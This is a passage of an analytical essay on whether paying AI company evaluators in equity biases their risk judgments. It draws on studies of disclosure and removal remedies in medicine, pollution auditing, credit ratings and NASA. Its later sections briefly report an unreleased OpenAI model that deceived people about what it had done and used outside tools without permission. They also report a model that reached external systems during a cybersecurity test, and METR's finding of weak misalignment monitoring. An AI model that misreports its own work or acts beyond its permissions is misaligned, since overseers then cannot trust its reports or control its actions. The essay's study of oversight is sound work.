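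In 2021, the government extended the register to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists, which made a national test possible. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this group with doctors, whom the register already covered, in a sample of 1.25 million clinicians. After the change, the generic share of the newly covered group's prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors'. About 15 percent of the group's prescriptions had been for non-generic drugs, so this removed roughly one in 65 of those. Nadeem and colleagues judged the effect probably too small to matter clinically.

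The test may understate what disclosure can do. Just over half of the active prescribers in the newly covered group received any payments, and those who did averaged about $502 a year, against $2,697 for doctors. Payments that small may not have created any bias for disclosure to correct. The two groups' generic shares were also diverging slightly before 2021, so the researchers had to adjust for that trend, and an effect as small as 0.23 points depends heavily on the adjustment.

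AI company employees have far larger stakes, and registers seem to deter the largest recipients least. Lexchin reports that between 2014 and 2018, payments fell for American doctors who received less than $50,000 a year, but those above that level got as much as before or more. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that the Massachusetts doctors who accepted the most after the law did not significantly change their prescribing. If employees responded to a register of shareholdings in the same way, a recent hire might sell but a founder probably would not.

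A register could also work by warning patients, but few seem to use it. Sah cites a study in which only 8 percent of participants managed to find their own doctor on a payments website. Public Citizen (2024), an advocacy group, found little evidence that people use Open Payments to choose a clinician, although the register lists more than 15 million payments for 2023. Even the Cleveland Clinic's letters, which gave patients the information directly, did not change their trust. AI regulators would have only a few companies to follow, so they could at least find the information.

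Disclosure has no better a record in medical research, where authors have to declare their industry ties. In *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, Graham, Grundy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 studies of rules meant to limit bias from such ties, 16 of which examined a policy's effects. They concluded that disclosure was "not particularly effective" at reducing the risk of bias. They left out studies of clinical practice, so their conclusion doesn't cover the prescribing research above. They also found little research on remedies other than disclosure.

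### Limits on sales visits

Researchers have studied removal more closely in prescribing. Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices to promote particular drugs, a practice called detailing, and the representatives often bring lunch or small gifts. Between 2006 and 2012, many American academic medical centers restricted these visits. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used more than 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at 19 of these centers with 24,593 similar doctors without such restrictions.

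Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points in that share, a relative drop of nearly 9 percent. The average unpromoted drug gained 0.84 points, from 14.2 percent. More than 95 percent of the unpromoted drugs were generics, according to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns*. Here, unlike in Massachusetts, doctors seem to have switched drugs instead of prescribing less.

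Prescribing changed significantly at only nine of the 19 centers, and differences in their policies seem to explain much of the variation. Eleven centers limited gifts and representatives' access to the building, and had a way to enforce the rules. Eight of those saw a significant change, compared with one of the eight centers that lacked at least one of these measures.

No center banned visits completely. In Rea (2017), *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, Larkin said that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts, and that such gifts may therefore have been an important part of the reps' influence. If a meal can shift prescribing, cutting an evaluator's equity from $10 million to $1 million might reduce its influence on their judgment by less than 90%. Unlike shares, however, a meal also creates a personal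 obligation to the person who brought it.

Larkin acknowledged that the study can't prove the policies caused the change. The centers chose their own policies, and a hospital that bans gifts may also be teaching its doctors to distrust marketing. Two of Larkin's coauthors, Loewenstein and Sah, were already skeptical of disclosure because of their earlier experiments. The study also measured doctors' behavior, not the accuracy of their judgments. Generics are cheaper and usually as good, but Larkin and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better.

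The results don't establish that removal works better than disclosure, either. When Chao and Larkin included both kinds of policy in one model, the Massachusetts law reduced branded prescriptions by 0.129 per doctor, drug and month, and the medical centers' policies by 0.035. Because the Massachusetts law combined several remedies, its larger effect may support using them together.

In an editorial on the study, Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned that doctors who see fewer sales representatives may also learn less about new drugs. AI companies could avoid this problem, because evaluators learn nothing about a model from owning shares, and those paid in cash can still talk to the people who built it. The problem would return if a company met its duty to avoid conflicts by handing evaluation to outsiders with poor access.

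Restrictions early in a career may have lasting effects. Lexchin describes a study in which doctors who had attended medical schools that restricted gifts later prescribed two of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs less. None of the three was a breakthrough. In another study, psychiatrists who had trained under such restrictions later prescribed fewer heavily promoted antidepressants, especially if the restrictions had been strict. This adds to the case for starting new AI evaluators on cash pay. However, students who dislike marketing may have preferred the stricter schools, and the doctors trained under these restrictions had not spent years taking gifts first.

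### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that removing a conflict of interest can make reports more accurate comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. The regulator knew this, so the conflict was in effect already disclosed.

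Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year trial, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
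- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Out of every 100 factories, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A clean report could therefore raise a regulator's estimate of the chance that a factory complied from 41 percent to at most 44 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

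Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

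The improvement was large, and unlike most of the medical studies, the trial measured accuracy directly. But it tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fixed fee. Without checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might have stayed at home and invented the readings. Checks alone might also have helped, even if factories had kept paying the auditors.

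An AI company that paid its own evaluators in cash would make a smaller change than the researchers made in Gujarat. The evaluators would have a fixed income, but the company would still choose and promote them, and could fire them. Outside auditors could come closer to the Gujarat system if someone other than the company assigned and paid them. But checks on their work, like the fines discussed earlier, would work only for claims that someone else can test.

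The trial also provides little evidence about sincere bias. An auditor who records a figure just under the legal limit when the chimney is emitting far more is almost certainly making it up. The new system gave auditors a reason to report what they measured, but an AI evaluator who honestly misreads an ambiguous result would need a different kind of help.

### Moody's and the stock analysts

Borrowers pay Moody's to rate how likely they are to repay their debts. Moody's was a small part of Dun & Bradstreet until 2000, when it became a separate company with its own listed shares. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), Simi Kedia, Shivaram Rajgopal and Xing Zhou studied how this change affected Moody's ratings. They compared Moody's with its main rival, Standard & Poor's, because that firm's parent company had been publicly traded throughout.

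They found that after the listing, Moody's became more generous to borrowers relative to Standard & Poor's, both for ordinary corporate bonds and for structured finance, which bundles many loans into new securities. The listing strengthened managers' financial stake in the ratings business instead of removing it. The value of Dun & Bradstreet's shares had depended on several businesses, whereas the value of Moody's shares depended almost entirely on ratings, so managers who held them gained more from pleasing borrowers.

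When employee shareholdings changed, Moody's also gained outside shareholders who followed its profits every quarter, and its managers might have felt that pressure even if they had been paid wholly in cash. The comparison with a rival also shows mainly that ratings became more generous. That does not necessarily make them less accurate, although a change that coincided with a stronger incentive is suspicious. Anthropic's recent listing is a smaller change in this respect, because its employees already held shares in a company with one main business.

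Stock analysts at investment banks recommended shares to investors while their banks sought fees from the same companies, and the analysts' pay often depended partly on those fees. Some had privately ridiculed shares that they recommended in public, so at least part of the problem was in what they reported rather than what they believed. In 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in a settlement with American regulators. They also had to separate research from investment banking, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue and supply customers with independent research.

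Brad Barber and colleagues, in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (2006), found that buy recommendations fell from 74 percent of the total in mid-2000 to 42 percent in mid-2003. Much of that fall came before the settlement, as share prices collapsed and regulators introduced new rules on disclosure and analysts' independence, so removing the banking incentive can't explain all of it.

It is less clear whether the recommendations became more useful. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Ohad Kadan and colleagues, 2009) measured how informative recommendations were by how share prices responded. After the reforms, analysts issued fewer optimistic recommendations, and these became more informative. Neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more common but less informative, and recommendations overall became less informative. Analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer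 more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations.

This resembles the earlier numerical example, in which removing the conflict made alarms less convincing and reassurance more convincing. Investors lose money from both kinds of error, so this may be a worse trade-off for them than for someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model. The recommendations may also have become less informative overall for other reasons. Many banks simplified their rating scales around the same time, which would have made recommendations vaguer even if analysts had been impartial.

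In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Mike Stegemoller compared banks that had signed the settlement with those that had not. They found that analysts' favoritism toward their banks' clients fell substantially at the banks that signed but persisted at the others, even though the new industry-wide rules applied to both groups. As at the medical centers, removal seems to have worked where somebody enforced it, though the banks that signed had also just been through a humiliating public investigation.

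### Google's internal prediction markets

Google offered employees a modest accuracy bonus by letting them bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use a product. They bet play money that they could exchange for chances to win prizes. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz analyzed the results, along with those from Ford and an unnamed materials company, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015).

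Across the three companies, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25 percent. But Google's market overestimated the chances of outcomes that would be good for Google, despite the reward for accuracy. The outcome of every question later became known, so these results measure accuracy and not just attitude.

In an earlier analysis, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2009), Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that the optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising, and that new employees tended to bet on the optimistic side. People who sat within a few feet of each other also made similar bets. The link with the share price fits an effect of equity, but a rising price may just put employees in a good mood. New employees usually had less time to accumulate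 shares, so their optimism fits better with the idea that companies attract people who believe in them.

Google's employees owned shares throughout, and the prizes were trivial compared with their pay. The study therefore can't show what would have happened without equity or with a large reward for accuracy. It does show that apparently sincere optimism can persist among able people who have a reason to be accurate and nothing obvious to gain from a misleading bet.

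The bias shrank over time. Experienced traders and those with good records tended to bet against it, while less skilled traders dropped out. An AI company could use the same process for questions that will soon be answered, such as whether outside testers will get past a new safeguard within a month. It could then give evaluators with good records more weight on questions that won't be answered soon, although someone who forecasts safeguards well may not judge a remote catastrophe as well.

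### Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk

People can badly underestimate a danger without owning any part of the organization that creates it. In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people in the program how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers, he wrote in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates, and the managers gave the lowest.

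Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. The program eventually made 135 flights and lost two shuttles. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent if the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000. The shuttle changed over the years, so this isn't a perfect test, but the managers' figure was plainly wrong.

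Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
| --- | --- |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's own engineers, as a conflict of interest would predict. But NASA's managers, who were government employees with no equity at stake, were ten times more optimistic than the manufacturer's engineers. The most pessimistic person may also have been wrong. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, which would have been somewhat lucky if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight and very lucky if it was 2 in 100, unless later improvements made the engines safer.

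NASA's managers did have other things at stake, since the agency depended on Congress for its budget and had promised frequent flights. Feynman offered two explanations for their figure, without claiming to know which was right. They might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect the agency's funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had almost no idea what their own engineers thought.

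Past success may have helped the managers believe it. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, and NASA kept flying because those flights had returned safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot doesn't make the next one safe. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Thiokol had a valuable contract to protect, so money was probably part of the pressure, but it came through the customer relationship and the managers' jobs.

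A history of one accident can't measure how much any of these pressures mattered, and investigators look harder for ignored warnings after a disaster than after a safe flight. Still, NASA's engineers already had realistic estimates. Feynman obtained some by asking three engineers and their manager to write down their answers separately, and the engineers' answers were about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. An AI company's board could do the same before a release, and would learn more from the separate answers than from a single figure that had already passed through management.

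## Evidence from the AI companies themselves

No AI company appears to have let researchers randomly vary its evaluators' pay and compare the resulting risk estimates, as Duflo and her colleagues did with pollution auditors. The evidence from the industry consists of employees' statements about their own shares, a few cases in which someone gave up money or a company held back a release, some surveys and forecasts, and reviews by outsiders. A single case can show that people with equity sometimes stop a release, but not how often they fail to do so.

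### An argument about one employee's shares

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a job studying AI risk to help design the character of the Claude models. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that nobody had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. A commenter, who had also written the proposal to pay evaluators in cash, asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe.

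Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. Equity might bias his beliefs about a danger. Even if his beliefs were accurate, it might make him prefer the wrong decision, because the best outcome for a shareholder may not be the best for the world. He thought both problems were worst among leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He said refusing shares would go far toward solving them, though someone paid only in cash may also avoid annoying their employer.

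He decided to accept the equity for now, because the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted some of it for donations and some for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to reconsider as he learned more about the job and, in the meantime, to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares fell.

These precautions help less than they seem to. Someone who can live well without the shares has less to lose if a release is halted, but could still become much richer if it goes ahead. Waiting also has a drawback. In the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, advisers gave more biased advice when they learned about their commission before examining the investments. If Carlsmith reconsiders after two years at Anthropic, he will be judging evidence that he first read while expecting shares.

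He left an unusually full public record of his views before he joined, so readers can see whether his estimates change. Even a large change would be hard to interpret, because he will also have learned new facts and made new friends.

Carlsmith also worried that if safety researchers gave up equity and got nothing in return, some would choose to work on making models more powerful instead, since many good researchers care about both safety and money. Informal pressure on safety staff to refuse shares would have the same effect. This is a good objection to relying on individual sacrifice, but not to the cash-pay proposal.

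Drake Thomas, who has worked on training Anthropic's models, was less worried about equity. Thomas reported never having thought about the share price when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly, and added that someone really motivated by equity would put much more effort into reducing their taxes. Social surroundings seemed to Thomas a vastly larger source of bias, and choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco might affect a person's outlook ten times as much as the shares do.

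Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and research on the bias blind spot supports this. Thomas accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, and listed other pressures, including a stable, high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. The point about taxes is better evidence than the introspection because it concerns behavior, though many people who care about being rich also neglect their paperwork.

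Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their own equity to charity, and admitted that money promised to good causes could still bias a person. But colleagues with similar values hold far more equity and plan to give much of it to similar causes. Thomas therefore estimated that an altruist at Anthropic who personally owned no shares would still have 99 percent as much charitable reason to want the company to succeed.

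If that is right, cash pay would remove the selfish part of such an evaluator's conflict and leave nearly all of the altruistic part. Anthropic's donation matching increases the altruistic part. According to Thomas, the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. An employee with $10 million in shares who pledged half could direct $20 million to charity, and if the match is also in shares, all of that money would depend on the share price.

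Nobody has measured whether friends distort risk judgments more than shares do. The experiments on party loyalty and commissions used different tasks and scales, so their results can't settle the question. One participant thought the claim might well be true but drew the opposite lesson, that employees should refuse the equity and have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around them. That follows if refusing costs little, but it is costly for someone who would otherwise give the money to an effective charity.

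Participants also disagreed about whether a warning is more credible from someone who loses money by giving it. One suggested that this depends on the audience. Colleagues may listen to someone who can point out that they all stand to lose. Outsiders often can't tell what serves the company, and many believe that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, so a shareholder's warning sounds like marketing to them.

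### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. His announcement, which had more than 115 million views, said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left after four months at the company, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

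*Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reported that the researcher wanted governments to limit training to 5 percent of the computing power used for AI. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could have given him a reason to attack its rival Anthropic, but he criticized both companies. The limit would probably make OpenAI less valuable, so his shares make his position more convincing.

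Coxon's resignation shows that unvested equity doesn't keep everyone in their job. It is weak evidence about the people who stayed, since those who care least about the money are the most likely to give it up. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. That timing would fit the idea that vesting delays protest, but people may also need years to become disillusioned.

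The case also offers little evidence on whether equity makes risk estimates less accurate. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what a race would make the company do later, and thought its staff were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. Paying staff in cash instead of equity would not remove that sort of fear.

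Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger almost certainly holds equity, as nearly all of his colleagues do. Like Carlsmith's post, his reply is evidence against the crude view that people with shares can't admit that AI is very dangerous.

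But it is much easier to say that AI in general could be catastrophic than to report that next month's model is dangerous. The general statement doesn't block a release, and at a company that admires caution it may even improve the speaker's standing. An employee could sincerely put the long-run danger at 20 percent and still find an innocent explanation for every worrying result from the model they are testing.

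Coxon later said that AI companies talk about slowing down mainly to appease employees who might otherwise leave in large numbers. If he is right, the threat of employees quitting restrains the companies, and unvested equity weakens that restraint by making it expensive to leave.

OpenAI once used vested equity in a similar way. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders described the agreements that he and others who had worked on safety received when they left the company. They stood to lose millions of dollars in vested equity if they said anything negative about OpenAI. The company kept the agreements secret from current employees and rolled them back only after they became public. Until then, Saunders pointed out, OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its internal safety group and pressured that person not to speak to the public or the government.

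This is the clearest evidence from an AI company that equity can suppress what evaluators report. The effect doesn't depend on unconscious bias or on how a release would affect the share price. Publishing the size of people's holdings would not have prevented it. Cash pay would have, because an employer can't easily threaten to take back money already in someone's bank account. A ban on such agreements would also work, and would let employees keep their equity.

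Saunders also wrote that an early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and handling dangerous models, defined a "Critical" level of risk but did not say whether the company would release a model that reached it. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the top two risk levels unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. These employees were paid partly in equity and still pushed for a rule that could cost the company money. However, Saunders wrote that many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion later left.

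He concluded that decisions about severe risks should include people who don't have vast amounts of money or power at stake. He added that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might fail. This applies particularly to safety researchers, because someone who designed a safeguard has a reason to believe in it regardless of how they are paid.

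### Overseers without shares

A few AI company leaders have had no direct equity, which makes them a rough test of removing equity. The best-known is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who reassured Congress that he had no equity in the company, according to Vox Media. He later acknowledged a small indirect interest through a fund at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that he also failed to tell the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it.

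Altman's lack of a direct stake did not make OpenAI slow or cautious. Under him it released ChatGPT and raised money on a scale few companies have matched. Fame, power and belief in the mission can evidently drive a leader who gains little from the share price. But OpenAI might have moved faster still if he had owned a tenth of it. The more useful lesson is that a statement like Altman's could earn trust while leaving out smaller or less direct interests, since advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments gained trust by announcing that they had no conflict.

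In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the four directors who made the decision were outsiders with no equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of those employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed along with the company.

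The directors were willing to risk destroying billions of dollars of other people's wealth, as advocates of disinterested oversight want, but they could not make their decision last. Employees with equity had a financial reason to want it reversed, but they also had reasons of loyalty, and the board had explained itself badly. The dispute was about Altman's honesty rather than the danger of a particular model, so it offers no evidence that people without shares estimate risk more accurately. It does suggest that removing a few overseers' equity might achieve little if everyone who carries out their decisions keeps theirs. Saunders lost confidence in both that board's ability to govern and the good faith of OpenAI's leaders.

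Overseers also need time and information. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded with Tyler Whitmer in November 2025, described the company's board committee for safety and security as having four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. Such a committee will mostly see the evidence that management prepares, and management's own conflicts of interest may already have shaped that evidence.

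Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust faces some of the same difficulties. Thomas obtained the company's March 2025 certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and published it. By Thomas's reading, stockholders could overrule the trust with 85 percent of the voting stock, or with large majorities of both the founders and particular groups of investors. For certain decisions, the board might also need either the vote of a director chosen by investors or the votes of at least 61 percent of all directors. The trust could appoint three directors, who would make up 60 percent of a five-member board, just below that threshold.

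Thomas thought these decisions might include firing the chief executive but could not tell, because a separate agreement with investors specifies them. The company's listing may have changed these terms since. Thomas worried most about how much the trust's members knew about AI safety and how closely they were involved, rather than about the trust's formal power.

### The model OpenAI did not release

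The best evidence that people with equity can make a costly decision is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* on September 28 that the company had planned to launch the model in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more willing to proceed without permission, sometimes by using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release.

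OpenAI delayed its latest model over security concerns, and the warnings came from its own researchers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The pause followed an August incident in which an unreleased model gained access to external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

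OpenAI pays much of its staff in shares, so these decisions show that employees with equity sometimes raise alarms and that their leaders sometimes listen. The decisions are weaker evidence that equity does no harm.

Releasing the model might have been bad for OpenAI's business. A customer who hires an AI agent to do office work doesn't want one that lies about what it has done or tries to use tools it was told not to use. After a summer of reports about misbehaving AI systems, a public failure could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. Shareholders would therefore have had good reason to want the model held back. They would gain much less from holding back a model that served every paying customer well but could also help a terrorist.

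The delay was also short. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company may not have known in September how soon it could release one, but a pause of weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a line of research.

The judgment was also comparatively easy. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of the same two kinds of behavior, so staff had little room to interpret the results favorably. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has described a harder case, speaking only for himself. He said that if an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could be sure, his decision would depend on what a pause would achieve. It might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh and carry on. Someone who wanted to continue could easily convince themselves that a pause would be ignored.

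The public also sees only the releases that companies cancel, not the others they should have canceled. If impartial reviewers would have stopped ten models over the past few years, reporters would have a cancellation to write about whether the companies' own staff had stopped nine of them or only one. Zeff called this cancellation rare, but cancellations would be rare either if companies ignored most dangers or if few models had been dangerous.

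Finally, OpenAI made the decision under pressure from many directions. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described it as part of a broader push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. That pressure may have outweighed the effect of the shares without removing it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether to release a dangerous product. A company that decides well under scrutiny may decide differently once public attention has moved on.

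### Surveys and forecasts

No published survey appears to have examined whether researchers with equity give lower estimates of risk than researchers without it. The largest survey of AI researchers, reported by Katja Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 people, selected because they had published at leading conferences and not by employer or shareholdings. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

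Even a clear difference in risk judgments between companies and universities would be hard to interpret, because people choose where they work. Carlsmith's impression was that he worried more about AI escaping human control than the typical Anthropic employee or leader did. That is one newcomer's guess. Even if it is right, the gap could come entirely from who chooses to work there, since he formed his own view before he had any equity to bias it.

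Having no stake doesn't guarantee a higher estimate of the danger either. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Most superforecasters didn't have careers or fortunes that depended on AI. Their estimate may have been lower because they were more objective than the experts or because they knew less.

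Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were closer and slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

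The people with the largest financial stakes made some of the best forecasts. They had seen unreleased models and knew their companies' plans, and that knowledge is a good reason not to exclude insiders from risk assessment just because they have a conflict of interest.

Leaders whose forecasts proved accurate may still have been biased. A leader who wants to attract investors has a reason to forecast rapid progress, and when progress is faster than most people expect, an exaggerated forecast can look accurate. Suppose the available evidence supports a forecast of 100, a leader inflates it to 120, and the outcome is 115. The leader's forecast is off by 5, while an honest one would be off by 15. Only a longer record, including some periods of disappointing progress, could show whether leaders knew more than others or were exaggerating.

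A good record of predicting AI progress is also weak evidence of good judgment about risk. Equity gives a leader a reason to call the next model both very capable and safe, so it encourages high forecasts of progress but low estimates of risk. The two judgments are connected, since someone who underestimates what a model can do will probably underestimate what it can do in the wrong hands. But forecasters can soon check their predictions of revenue or test scores, while they can't do the same for their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

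### Outside reviewers, and who pays them

Without a record of outcomes, the next best check is for someone else to judge the same evidence. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its makers' intentions. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

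METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk was low counts somewhat against the idea that equity had badly distorted the company's estimate. If the risk had been obviously high and only their shares had kept employees from admitting it, an outside reviewer should have noticed. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so both may have agreed because they were missing the same evidence. They also agreed only on the word "low", which could cover quite different probabilities.

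The disagreement about why the risk is low may matter more than the agreement that it is low. A company that thinks its safeguards keep the risk low can expect it to stay low when the next model is more capable. But if the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as those limitations disappear. A company that trusts its safeguards too much could therefore estimate the risk correctly this year and get it badly wrong next year. Employees might trust the safeguards too much because they own shares, but they might equally do so because they built the safeguards, as Saunders would expect.

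METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of only the public version could not have made that correction, even knowing how many shares each author owned. METR needed access to the withheld evidence, and got it because Anthropic cooperated.

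Reviewers also have financial interests. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, examined the funding of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach at the AI company Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models. Redwood depended on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The next wave of such funding, $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. Some of that money is expected to come from equity that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged to charity.

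A nonprofit researcher in this position owns no shares, so a register of holdings would not reveal the interest and a switch to cash pay would not remove it. The interest is much weaker than an employee's, because a single review is unlikely to move the share price much and the reviewer may never receive any of the money. Still, an organization that hopes for a grant from a company's founders has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

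Laws and voluntary agreements will soon make outside reviews routine. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The federal government is relying on a voluntary accord it signed with AI companies in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

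Under the accord, each company will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The Illinois law requires auditors to be independent, but in ordinary financial auditing a firm can count as independent if it owns no shares in its client, even if it depends on the client's fees. Unless the state assigns auditors or pays them from a common fund, developers will normally choose and pay their own.

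The timing gives the companies further influence. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so a company can choose a firm before anyone has settled what the firm must check. An audit of internal controls may also show only that a company followed its own procedures. The tester who believed a risk was 6 percent but reported 4 percent could have completed every required test and form.

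An AI company would find it harder than a Gujarati factory to get away with a plainly false report, because its models are public and thousands of outsiders test them. But its auditors may depend on it more, because the accord covers only six companies. An auditor that specializes in them would lose a sixth of its potential clients by offending one.
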